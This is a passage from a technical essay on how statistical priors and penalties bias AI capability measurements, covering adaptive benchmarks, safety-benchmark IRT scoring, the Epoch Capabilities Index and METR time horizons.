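Leaving dates out still biases the result, because a prior shared by all models shrinks the measured trend just as it shrinks measured change in one person. In the example, growth of 1 unit per year would appear as 0.77. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives every AI version a standard normal prior and uses the posterior means as its measure of capability. It uses the posterior standard deviations to bound how much this shrinkage could affect its results.

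NAEP's distinction between groups and individuals also applies here. A model that includes release date can estimate the average rate of progress without this attenuation, if the trend it assumes has the right shape. But the individual scores it produces aren't independent evidence of that progress.

The shape of the trend is hard to establish. The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* models AI ability as a function of release date, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Four trend shapes fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The average predicted date for reaching tasks that take a person 125 years was July 2032 with a linear trend in ability and December 2029 with a quadratic one. With older models included, the data had a kink that a single smooth trend had trouble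 following.

One safeguard is to estimate abilities first and look for a trend afterwards. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) does this with METR's data on 26 AI systems. It lets each system's ability vary freely and uses release dates only for plotting, so the growth in its chart is an empirical result. *BRIDGE* (2026) also takes its trend from the estimated abilities, using the best model from each two-month release window. But it estimates those abilities with hierarchical priors, so some shrinkage could remain.

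A second safeguard is to check the fitted trend against a model without one. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which studies how well AI performs tasks from the labour market, compares a linear trend in release date with a more flexible model and finds the straight line a reasonable fit. For a single new AI model, the equivalent check is to report its ML or Warm estimate beside the score from the trend prior. The difference between them shows how much of the reported progress depends on the assumed trend.

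## Fluid Benchmarking and its extension to safety tests

Running a language model through every question of a large benchmark is slow and expensive, so several research groups now give models adaptive tests of a few dozen items instead. The prior affects scores most when tests are this short, and the models people most want to score are often stronger than those used to calibrate the items.

### How Fluid Benchmarking scores a model

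In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 102 language models to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark and held the item parameters fixed. When a new language model is tested, the program updates the MAP estimate of its ability after each answer and picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate. The test ends after a set number of items.

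Hofmann and colleagues mainly wanted to track models during training, so they tested six models at 61 to 94 saved stages each. As one check, they used a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten items per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by an average of 20.0 places using plain accuracy on random items and 10.1 using Fluid Benchmarking. With 500 items, the errors fell to 9.1 and 8.3, so the method helps most when the test is short.

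The paper doesn't state the mean or standard deviation of the prior behind its MAP scores. Its formula for the score contains only the likelihood, and the hierarchical priors it describes are for the calibration step. The prior strongly affects scores on short tests. For example, on ten items with discrimination 1 and difficulty 4, a model whose true ability is 4 has an expected score of about 2.8 under a standard normal prior and 3.9 under a prior with a standard deviation of 4.

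### Items that no calibration model solved

Hofmann and colleagues write that ability estimates are "not inherently upper bounded" by the abilities of the 102 calibration models. A new model can score higher than all of them if it solves more of the hard items. But they warn that if none of the 102 models solved a group of items, calibration provides no evidence about which of those items are harder and effectively gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than the calibration group soon reaches these items, which the fixed parameters don't distinguish by difficulty.

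If the shared difficulty is 3, a new model that solves half of the unsolved items gets an ML estimate of 3, whether the items' true difficulties are around 3 or around 6. Adaptive selection also has no basis for choosing among these items, because items with the same difficulty and discrimination provide the same information.

Some unsolved items may also have wrong answer keys. Hofmann and colleagues found that mislabeled items usually have low discrimination, which keeps them out of the adaptive test. On MMLU, an adaptive test of 100 items contained 0.01 mislabeled items on average, while a random test of the same length contained 0.75. But that average comes from models in training. Once a model is given the unsolved items, more of its items might be mislabeled, and it would lose credit for right answers.

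Their remedy is to refit the item parameters regularly with results from newer models.

### A thousand items against a narrow prior

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* extends the method to six safety benchmarks, each with 100 to 11,435 items and answers from 29 to 82 models. An answer counts as correct if it is safe, so ability here means how reliably a model behaves safely. The scoring prior is standard normal, and the paper calls its shrinkage beneficial when a model has answered few items.

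One of the benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team, consists of 1,000 adversarial dialogues that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Of the 77 models tested on it, 67 gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, so the raw scores barely separate them. But their MAP estimates run from 1.19 to 6.06. In a standard normal population, only about one member in a billion is above 6, so the prior didn't keep the estimates near its mean.

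This follows from the scoring equation for MAP. Under a standard normal prior, an estimate of 6 requires the number of safe answers, weighted by discrimination, to exceed the number expected at that ability by six, however long the test is. If every item has a discrimination of 1, this surplus is 0.6% of the answers on a test of 1,000 items but 30% on a test of 20.

Even with 1,000 items, the prior probably lowered the top score. The paper mentions a model with a safety score of 0.999, which means one unsafe answer. If that is the model at 6.06 and every discrimination is 1, the equation implies that a typical model at 6.06 would give about seven unsafe answers. Maximum likelihood would place the model higher, at the ability where a typical model gives only one unsafe answer.

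The prior is also centred well below most of the models on this benchmark. A standard normal distribution has 12% of its values above 1.19, but at least 87% of the models scored that high. The calibration's prior on difficulties is also centred on 0, and with 1,000 difficulties and only 77 abilities, the difficulties mostly determine where zero falls. Zero is therefore close to the difficulty of an average item, which is easy for nearly all the models.

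Early shrinkage reduces noise, as the paper argues, but on this benchmark it pulls almost every model's estimate toward a value well below the model's ability, and the first items are too easy for almost all of the models. A prior fitted to the calibration models' abilities would be a better starting point.

### The same model on 20 or 50 items

The prior lowers the score of a model with an ability of 6 much more on a short test than on a long one. The table shows the model's MAP score under a standard normal prior, assuming that every item has a discrimination of 1 and that the model answers the expected number of items correctly.

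| Item difficulty | 20 items | 50 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.11 | 2.78 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 4.09 | 4.79 | 5.88 |
| 6 | 4.92 | 5.55 | 5.98 |

The last row is the best case, because the items' difficulty exactly matches the model's ability. Even so, the model's score is about 1.1 units too low with 20 items and 0.45 too low with 50. The middle row is more realistic for a strong model, because a real bank calibrated with a standard normal prior on difficulty is unlikely to contain many items near 6. In that row, the score is 1.9 units too low with 20 items and 1.2 too low with 50.

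More discriminating items help only if they are hard enough. Doubling the discrimination raises the 20-item score from 4.92 to 5.71 when the items have difficulty 6, but leaves it at about 4.1 when they have difficulty 3. The model already answers nearly all of the easier items correctly, so making them more discriminating adds little information about its ability.

Moving the prior has a larger effect. If the calibration models had a mean ability of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a prior with that mean and standard deviation would raise the score on 20 items of difficulty 3 from 4.09 to 5.23.

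A short adaptive test that starts at 0 also limits the score, as with Owen's method, even if the bank contains items of every difficulty. With MAP scoring and items of discrimination 1 whose difficulty matches the current estimate, a model that answers everything correctly reaches 2.5 after ten items, 4.0 after twenty and about 7.0 after fifty. Of these three tests, only the fifty-item one could give a model with an ability of 6 a score that high.

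A test can therefore have enough items to reproduce a ranking but too few to reproduce a scale. In the safety study, 51 adaptively chosen items from Anthropic Red Team gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. A test of about that length could easily understate the strongest model's ability by half a unit or more.

### A standard error that cannot exceed the prior's width

The usual standard error of a MAP score, 1/√(1/σ² + I), counts the prior as information. Since I is never negative, the standard error cannot exceed σ, the prior's standard deviation. Under a standard normal prior, a model that has answered no items has a score of 0 with a standard error of 1.

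This can be misleading. For example, when a model with a true ability of 6 takes 20 items of difficulty 0, its MAP score is 2.11 and the formula gives a standard error of 0.58. At the model's true ability, these items provide 0.05 units of information, which corresponds to an ML standard error of 4.5.

Stopping rules can make this a practical problem. Many adaptive tests end once the standard error falls to a chosen threshold, and the prior supplies part of the required precision before the examinee answers any items. The next table shows how many items are needed if each item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the current ability estimate.

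| Threshold | No prior | Prior standard deviation 1 | Prior standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 45 | 41 | 29 |

The four items that a standard normal prior saves matter little at a threshold of 0.3 but are nearly half the test at 0.7. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.5, any threshold of 0.5 or above is met before the test begins. This is a particular risk when the prior is fitted to a few similar models, because such priors are often narrow.

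The test also stops while a strong model's score is still far too low. Suppose a bank's hardest items have difficulty 3, the prior is standard normal, and the test stops once the standard error falls to 0.5. If a model with ability 6 receives only those hardest items, the test ends after about 14 of them with a score of 3.8. That score is 2.2 too low, an error more than four times the reported standard error.

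Hofmann and colleagues demonstrated a stopping rule of this kind on one model in training. Their threshold was the average ability gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard, and the test needed between about 20 and more than 80 items to reach it. A threshold that strict makes the prior less likely to end the test early. But the gap between calibration models is the wrong standard for a new model far above all of them, because people want to know how far above the group it is.

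### What rank correlations miss

A compressed scale would probably not have shown up in either paper's results, because both papers measure success mainly by ranks. The safety study's main measure is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the models' order on the short test with their order on the full benchmark.

If five models with true abilities of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 each take 50 items of difficulty 3, their expected scores under a standard normal prior are 1.81, 2.78, 3.65, 4.35 and 4.79. The rank correlation between true abilities and expected scores is 1, and the Pearson correlation, which takes distances into account, is 0.99. Yet the best model's lead over the next shrinks from 1 to 0.44.

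Hofmann and colleagues used three measures of quality besides test length, and none of them would reveal uniform shrinkage:

- Validity is the distance between predicted and actual ranks.
- Saturation is the rank correlation between a model's score and its stage of training.
- Variance adds up the changes in score from one stage to the next and divides the sum by the overall change, so halving every score leaves it the same.

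These measures are sensible for checking whether a training run is still improving, but they give little information about how large the improvement is.

Neither study chose its test models for being stronger than the calibration group. The safety study repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 such splits. A random draw will sometimes include the strongest model, but on average the ten are no stronger than the others, so the prior suits both groups about equally well. Hofmann and colleagues separated the groups more strictly, removing from the calibration set any model from the same family as a test model, but they chose their six test models because the models' training stages were public. Testing on newer, stronger models requires a separate design, which a later section describes.

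The safety study also includes fixed short tests, which could suit a stronger newcomer even less. One method ranks items by their total information across the calibration models and keeps the top ones, so it favours items that suit most of those models. With 51 items from Anthropic Red Team, its rank correlation was only 0.68, compared with 0.79 for random items scored by MAP. Another method, which draws equally from four bands of difficulty, reached 0.89. It should also leave more hard items for a model above the group, although none can be harder than the hardest in the benchmark.

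*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. It also scores models by MAP with a standard normal prior, but its main criterion is a more demanding measure, the error in predicting a model's full-benchmark score. On several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted that score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. By 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

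This measure can still miss shrinkage, because a regression converts the ability estimate into the predicted score. The regression is fitted to the calibration models' short-test results and full scores, so if the prior compresses those models' ability estimates, the regression stretches them back out. It would have to extrapolate for a model more able than all of these, and random splits, which this study also used, rarely test that. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the same items will stay informative for future models.

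Their audit method depends on distances more directly. It re-estimates a model's ability from 40 items and compares the result with an earlier estimate to detect whether the model's behaviour has changed. For a model far from the prior's mean, the two estimates can differ just because the tests have different lengths. With items of difficulty 3, an unchanged model with an ability of 6 would score 5.88 on 1,000 items and 4.63 on 40, a false drop of 1.25. Using tests of equal length and similar difficulty would remove most of this difference.

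### Other adaptive tests of language models

Adaptive tests of language models differ widely in their priors. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend adaptive testing to answers scored on a continuous scale, such as translations rated for quality. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, test models' medical knowledge with items calibrated on people.

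| Test | Calibration group | Estimate | Prior | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 language models | MAP | Not stated | Ranks and training curves |
| *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* | Up to 82 language models | MAP | Mean 0, SD 1 | Rank correlation |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Up to 192 language models | MAP | Mean 0, SD 1 | Error in full score |
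| Zheng and colleagues | Over 40,000 medical students | EAP | Mean 0, SD 1 | Correlation with full-bank ability |
| Balkır and colleagues | 17 language models | Posterior mean | Median item difficulty, SD 5 | Rank correlation |

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also uses EAP, on the grounds that Warm's method becomes unstable when a model's first answers are all right or all wrong. It stops at a standard-error threshold but requires at least 30 items, which prevents the earliest false stops. Unlike most of these studies, it reports errors in ability. On HellaSwag, its estimates from 41 items differed from the whole-bank estimates by an average of 0.157. This measures distance on the ability scale, but an average over all models can hide a larger error for the strongest ones.

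The medical test is the clearest case of examinees whose ability exceeds the difficulty of the test's items. Its 2,815 multiple-choice questions come from a Chinese national examination, and medical students in their fourth or fifth year supplied the answers for calibration. Item difficulties range from −1.11 to 1.44. When 38 language models took the full test, 14 had ability scores above the difficulty of the hardest item. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 2.25, and answered 91% of the questions correctly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably be further above the hardest item.

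With the full bank, the prior shrinks these scores very little. The 2,815 items have an average discrimination of about 1 and still provide roughly 240 units of information at o1's ability, so the prior lowers o1's score by about 0.01. The adaptive version uses far fewer items and stops at a standard error of 0.3, so by the shrinkage formula it should lower a score of 2.25 to about 2.05.

The reported result is the opposite of shrinkage. o1 scored 2.42 after 73 adaptive items, and each of the top eight models scored 0.08 to 0.26 higher than on the full bank. Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is hard to reconcile with a standard error of 0.3, because two models whose true scores differ by 0.05 would change places about 45% of the time, and many neighbours on the list are that close. The individual adaptive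 scores are therefore weak evidence for or against shrinkage.

Their comparison with random items is more informative. For each model, they averaged the scores from 100 random tests of the same length as its adaptive test, which removes most of the noise but none of the bias. The strongest models' scores were clearly too low, and o1 fell from first place to third. This is consistent with the effect of a standard normal prior, which should pull a score of 2.25 down to about 2.0 on a test of 73 random items from this bank. Zheng and colleagues likewise describe the pattern as regression to the mean, and they attribute o1's lower rank to a lack of challenging items.

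Their simulations couldn't have revealed the problem, because they averaged the bias over examinees spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5, and the errors at the two ends largely cancel. The full bank's average bias was −0.0014, but a much shorter test could also have averaged near zero while misestimating everyone at the extremes.

Balkır and colleagues avoid most of the pull by using a wide prior centred on the median item difficulty. With 5 units of information from the items, this prior would lower the score of a model 6 units above the centre by 0.05. Their standard error includes only the items' information, so the prior can't make a test stop early. A wide prior gives less protection against noise in the first few answers, so they require at least ten items per model.

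They use ability only as an intermediate step toward a ranking and stop testing once they are confident about the order of neighbouring models. On average, their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the full benchmarks, against 0.62 for random sampling at the same cost. (Kendall's measure is based on how many pairs of models are in the right order.) In a separate test, they calibrated the items on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google and then ranked models from three other families. The correlation was 0.76, so the difficulties carried over reasonably well to unfamiliar models, though these weren't necessarily stronger than the models used for calibration.

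## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a penalty in a jointly fitted scale

Most of the adaptive tests described so far calibrate their items once and hold the parameters fixed while scoring a new AI model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to track overall progress in AI, instead estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together at each update. A strong new model therefore also changes the scale. The original version also penalized large parameter values. A squared penalty acts like a normal prior, so it could have pulled the strongest models toward the rest.

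### The formula and its penalty

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat a whole benchmark as one item and a model's percentage score as the answer:

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the two-parameter curve from the first section, with the model's capability C as the ability, the benchmark's D as the difficulty, and its slope α as the discrimination. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it.

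The data were 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model. The fit minimises

sum of (actual score − predicted score)² + penalty

To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the slope of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 1 and then shifted all the estimates so that WinoGrande's difficulty was 0. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

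The paper describes the penalty only as L2 regularization (a squared penalty) with a default strength of 0.1. It doesn't say which parameters the penalty covers or what value it pulls them toward. The robustness checks in the appendix vary the anchor benchmark, the choice of benchmarks, the minimum number of scores per model, the period covered and the shape of the curve, but not the strength of the penalty.

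Adding a constant to all 217 capabilities and difficulties changes no prediction. If the penalty pulls them all equally toward zero, it is smallest when their average is zero, so the fitted values average zero before the scale is shifted to WinoGrande. The penalty therefore pulls each value toward the average of all the models and benchmarks, which is well below the newest models.

The strength of the pull depends on how the program applies the 0.1. In a least-squares fit, a penalty of λC² on capability C is equivalent to a normal prior whose variance is the variance of the prediction errors divided by λ. Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098, so a typical prediction misses by about ten percentage points. If the program multiplies C² by 0.1, the equivalent prior has a standard deviation of 0.31. If it instead passes 0.1 × C to least-squares software, which squares the terms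 it receives, the penalty is only 0.01C² and the standard deviation is 0.99. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so one standard deviation is about seven months of progress in the first case and nearly two years in the second.

### How a new model moves the benchmarks

When the benchmark parameters are fixed, a new model's results affect only its own score. In a joint fit, they also inform the estimates for the benchmarks, and so for every other model that took those benchmarks.

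This matters most for a hard benchmark on which every earlier model did badly. Suppose two older models, with capabilities of 1.0 and 1.5, have taken such a benchmark and the stronger one scored 4%. For each of three possible scores of the weaker model, the table gives the curve that passes exactly through both models' scores.

| Score of the model at 1.0 | Slope | Difficulty | Capability implied by a score of 10% |
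|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

A change of two percentage points in one score, far less than the typical prediction error, moves the difficulty from 2.6 to 6.8. Ho and colleagues think their newest benchmarks have this problem. Most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the estimated difficulties are probably somewhat too high. If these parameters are held fixed when a new model is scored, an overestimated difficulty can make a strong model's score too high, as the last column shows.

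A joint fit corrects much of this error once it includes a strong model. If the model's other results place its ability at 2.5 and it scores 50% on the hard benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty must be about 2.5, whatever the earlier estimate was.

A reanalysis from February 2026 added several hard benchmarks to the index, including ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), and used the refitted capabilities to predict how long a task the newest models could complete. Claude Opus 4.6 came out well ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, largely because of its result on ARC-AGI-2, which had the highest fitted difficulty of any benchmark. On the only benchmark the two models had in common, they scored 63% and 65%.

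Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many benchmarks. Refitting with these results lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 even though neither model had answered any new questions.

Those two models had only three or four scores each in that analysis. Revisions are smaller when the data are denser. Epoch AI says published values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023, GPT-5's estimate fell only from 2.65 to 2.61.

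### How the penalty could compress the top

Suppose now that the penalty does cover capability, and measure capability from the value toward which it pulls. A model takes seven benchmarks, all with slope 3, and gets the scores one would expect from its true capability. (The slopes that Epoch AI now publishes for two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, correspond to roughly 2 and 5 on the paper's scale.) If the benchmark parameters are already known, the estimate is the capability at which

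7 × 3 × (score − P) × P(1 − P) = λC

where P is the predicted score. The factor P(1 − P) doesn't appear in the MAP equation from the first section. It comes from least squares, which counts an error of one percentage point equally at a score of 50% and at 96%. Since the factor falls from 0.25 at 50% to about 0.03 at 96%, scores near the ceiling do very little to offset the penalty.

| True capability | Benchmark difficulty | Expected score | Estimate, penalty 0.1C² | Estimate, penalty 0.01C² |
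|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1.55 | 1.0 | 84% | 1.45 | 1.54 |
| 2.10 | 1.0 | 96% | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| 2.10 | 2.1 | 50% | 2.05 | 2.09 |

The first three rows are each a year of progress apart. The second year's gain of 0.55 shrinks to 0.23 under the stronger penalty and to 0.42 under the weaker one. The last row shows that harder benchmarks remove most of this loss, so the index depends on a steady supply of them.

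The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the same loss of information with a simple model of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, implies an ECI of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% implies an ECI of 176 with an uncertainty of 4 points.

Harder benchmarks help less if only the new model can do them. Suppose a model with capability 3 has nearly perfect scores on seven benchmarks of difficulty 1 and scores 50% on a new benchmark of difficulty 3. The 50% score shows only that the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so a joint fit can lower both. Lowering them to 2.5 would reduce the model's predicted scores on the easier benchmarks from 99.8% to 98.9% and raise the predicted scores of older models with capability 1.5 on the hard benchmark from 1% to 5%. With ten older models, the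 squared error would rise by about 0.014, while even the weaker penalty would fall by 0.055. The fit would therefore place both the model and the hard benchmark too low.

A joint fit can also shrink all capabilities and difficulties by the same factor and steepen the slopes to compensate. Predictions then change only on WinoGrande, whose slope is fixed. This uniform shrinkage would lower the estimated rate of progress but not change the ratio between two rates. It also does not affect the published index, because that index fixes the scores of two particular models at 130 and 150.

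If the penalty pulls the slopes toward zero, it has the opposite effect, because flatter curves require larger differences in capability to explain the same scores. In METR's time horizons, the subject of the next section, a penalty raised the strongest models' scores.

### Biases in both directions

We can't say whether the original index understated or overstated the newest models' capabilities overall, because two errors have opposite effects. A penalty on capability lowers the estimate most for a model that scores near the maximum on its benchmarks, while overestimated difficulties raise the estimate for a model that has begun to make progress on a hard benchmark. The errors also interact, since a penalty on difficulties would reduce the overestimate.

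Flawed questions also bias scores downward. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model scores about 90%, but under the formula its score should approach 100%. The missing tenth then lowers the model's estimated capability or raises the benchmark's estimated difficulty. Ho and colleagues acknowledge such ceilings. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) suggests adding a ceiling for each benchmark so that saturation doesn't look like extreme difficulty. Its version of the index already includes a floor for guessing. It also includes a prior under which each release in a model family is expected to improve on the last, so it carries some of the risk of the trend priors discussed earlier.

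### What compression does to an acceleration

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this linear trend gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

Ho and colleagues also use the scale to look for accelerations in AI progress. Their procedure fits two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time, estimates where the lines meet, and flags an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without an acceleration, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

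On the real data, the lines met in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that point and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2. If the newest models had scored about 0.02 units higher, the second slope would have been 0.704 and the ratio would have crossed the threshold. That change is smaller than most of the losses in the penalty table. The difference between 1.95 and 2 means little in itself, but a distortion this small can change the result of the test.

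A larger distortion could hide an acceleration altogether. Suppose that progress doubles from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year, so that a model at 2.1 appears a year after one at 1.0, while the benchmarks stay at a difficulty of 1. In the penalty table, the measured gain is 0.71 under the stronger penalty and 0.96 under the weaker one, which is only 1.3 or 1.7 times the earlier rate. With new benchmarks of difficulty 2.1, the measured acceleration would be close to 2. The risk is greatest when AI progress outpaces the development of new benchmarks, which is also when people would most want a warning.

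The simulations let capabilities accelerate while benchmark difficulties continued at their old pace, so they included this situation. But they kept only scores between 5% and 95%, which removes many of the results for which a penalty matters most. Detection in practice could therefore take longer than two to three months.

The choice of curve also matters. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the logistic curve (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864). If both curves are equally steep at the midpoint, the logistic curve places a model that scores 95% about 1.6 times as far above the benchmark's difficulty as the straight line does. An acceleration measured mainly near the ceiling therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, with or without a penalty. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more generally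 that modelling assumptions dictate the index's intervals.

The acceleration is clearer in later data. In an analysis of scores from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without this ability. Any compression in the index at that time was too weak to hide this change, although the true ratio between the two rates could have been larger or smaller.

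*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) also relies on distances on the index, using them to measure how far the models in published studies trail the best model available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by 4.07 points a year. Compression at the top of the scale would make both figures too small, because each gap is measured from the best model.

### The Bayesian version

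Epoch AI replaced the method in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Emilia Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

The new version has no squared penalty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, capability and difficulty have flat priors from −50 to 50 on an internal scale where the typical slope is 1, a range so wide that the prior has practically no effect on any real model's estimate. Slopes have a lognormal prior with a spread estimated from the data. This should make very flat curves less likely, including the one that gave a difficulty of 6.8 in the earlier example. The published score is the posterior mean, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

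Removing the pull toward the group doesn't guarantee unbiased scores at the top. As explained earlier, a posterior mean with a flat prior tends to be too high when the items are easy for the examinee. The new version also assumes less noise in scores near 0% and 100%, so near-perfect scores now count for more than they did under least squares.

A perfect score needs special treatment, as it did on the school test, because the beta distribution that describes the scores cannot produce exactly 100%. Epoch AI changes such scores to 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the formula predicts 99.9% for a model 33 points above the difficulty and 99% for a model 22 points above it. That 11-point difference is about nine months of progress at the recent rate, though a model's other scores would usually reduce the effect. Tim H (2026) criticises the new version on this point in *Epoch's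 newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. As one safeguard, the index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The highest scores have risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 led the September data with 162.5. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 166 for Gemini 4 Argon, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and noted that it was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which predicted 168 for mid-November (90% interval 164 to 174). The extra 6 points would represent about five months of progress, but the trend came from the old method and the record appeared a week after the switch to the new one. Refitting all the models with the new method and recalculating the trend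 would show how much of the excess is real.

Anthropic uses a version of the index in its safety assessments. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes it as a way to track capability over time in evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, reports that this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The joint fit is also more fragile, because a few models' results determine how far apart the two sets of benchmarks lie on the scale.

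## METR's time horizons: a penalty that raised the strongest models' scores

A penalty on capability, which the original Epoch index may have had, lowers the scores of the best AI models. Until March 2026, METR's time horizons, another widely followed measure of AI progress, had an unintended penalty on a different parameter, and this penalty raised the best models' scores.

### A score in units of human time

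An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. GPT-4's horizon, for example, is about 4 minutes. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a second and 30 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

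P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item curve from the first section, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from human working times, so calibrating them doesn't require a group of AI models. The slope also varies by model instead of by item.

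The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve puts it further below the 50% horizon.

METR meant to choose h and β by maximum likelihood. The program instead maximised

C × log likelihood − β², with C = 10

METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, dates the correction to 3 March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR kept the penalty in the code but raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter.

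### Why a flatter curve moves the horizon outward

The squared penalty pulls every model's slope toward zero, which flattens its curve, but it does not act directly on h. For any given slope, the program therefore still picks the h that fits best. At that h, the curve predicts exactly as many successes as the model achieved, with each task counted by its weight in the fit.

A flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, so it has to predict more successes on long ones to keep the total number of predicted successes unchanged. If the model has solved most of the suite, the curve then falls to 50% at a longer task.

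An invented example shows the size of the effect. A strong model attempts 20 tasks at each of five lengths, and its results match a curve with a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.8 per doubling of task length. Suppose a penalty flattens the slope to 0.6. The table shows how many successes each curve predicts.

| Task length | Slope 0.8, horizon 8 hours | Slope 0.6, horizon 9.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
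| 4 minutes | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| 15 minutes | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| 1 hour | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| 4 hours | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| 16 hours | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Both columns add up to about 78 successes. The flatter curve gives 1.6 fewer successes on the four shorter lengths and 1.6 more on the 16-hour tasks, which raises the horizon from 8 hours to 9.6.

For a weak model, which fails most tasks, the flatter curve gains successes on the long tasks and has to lose them on the short ones, so the horizon moves inward:

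| Model | 50% horizon, slope 0.8 | 50% horizon, slope 0.6 | 80% horizon, slope 0.8 | 80% horizon, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 hours | 9.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Middling | 1 hour | 1 hour | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Weak | 7.5 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

METR found the same pattern in its own data. The penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, with less effect on models in between. It generally lowered the 80% horizons, especially for earlier models.

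For small changes in slope, there is a simple formula:

change in log h ≈ −(change in β / β) × (log h − m)

Here m is the average log task length, weighted by the information each task provides. Reducing the slope by 1% moves the horizon about 1% farther from this average.

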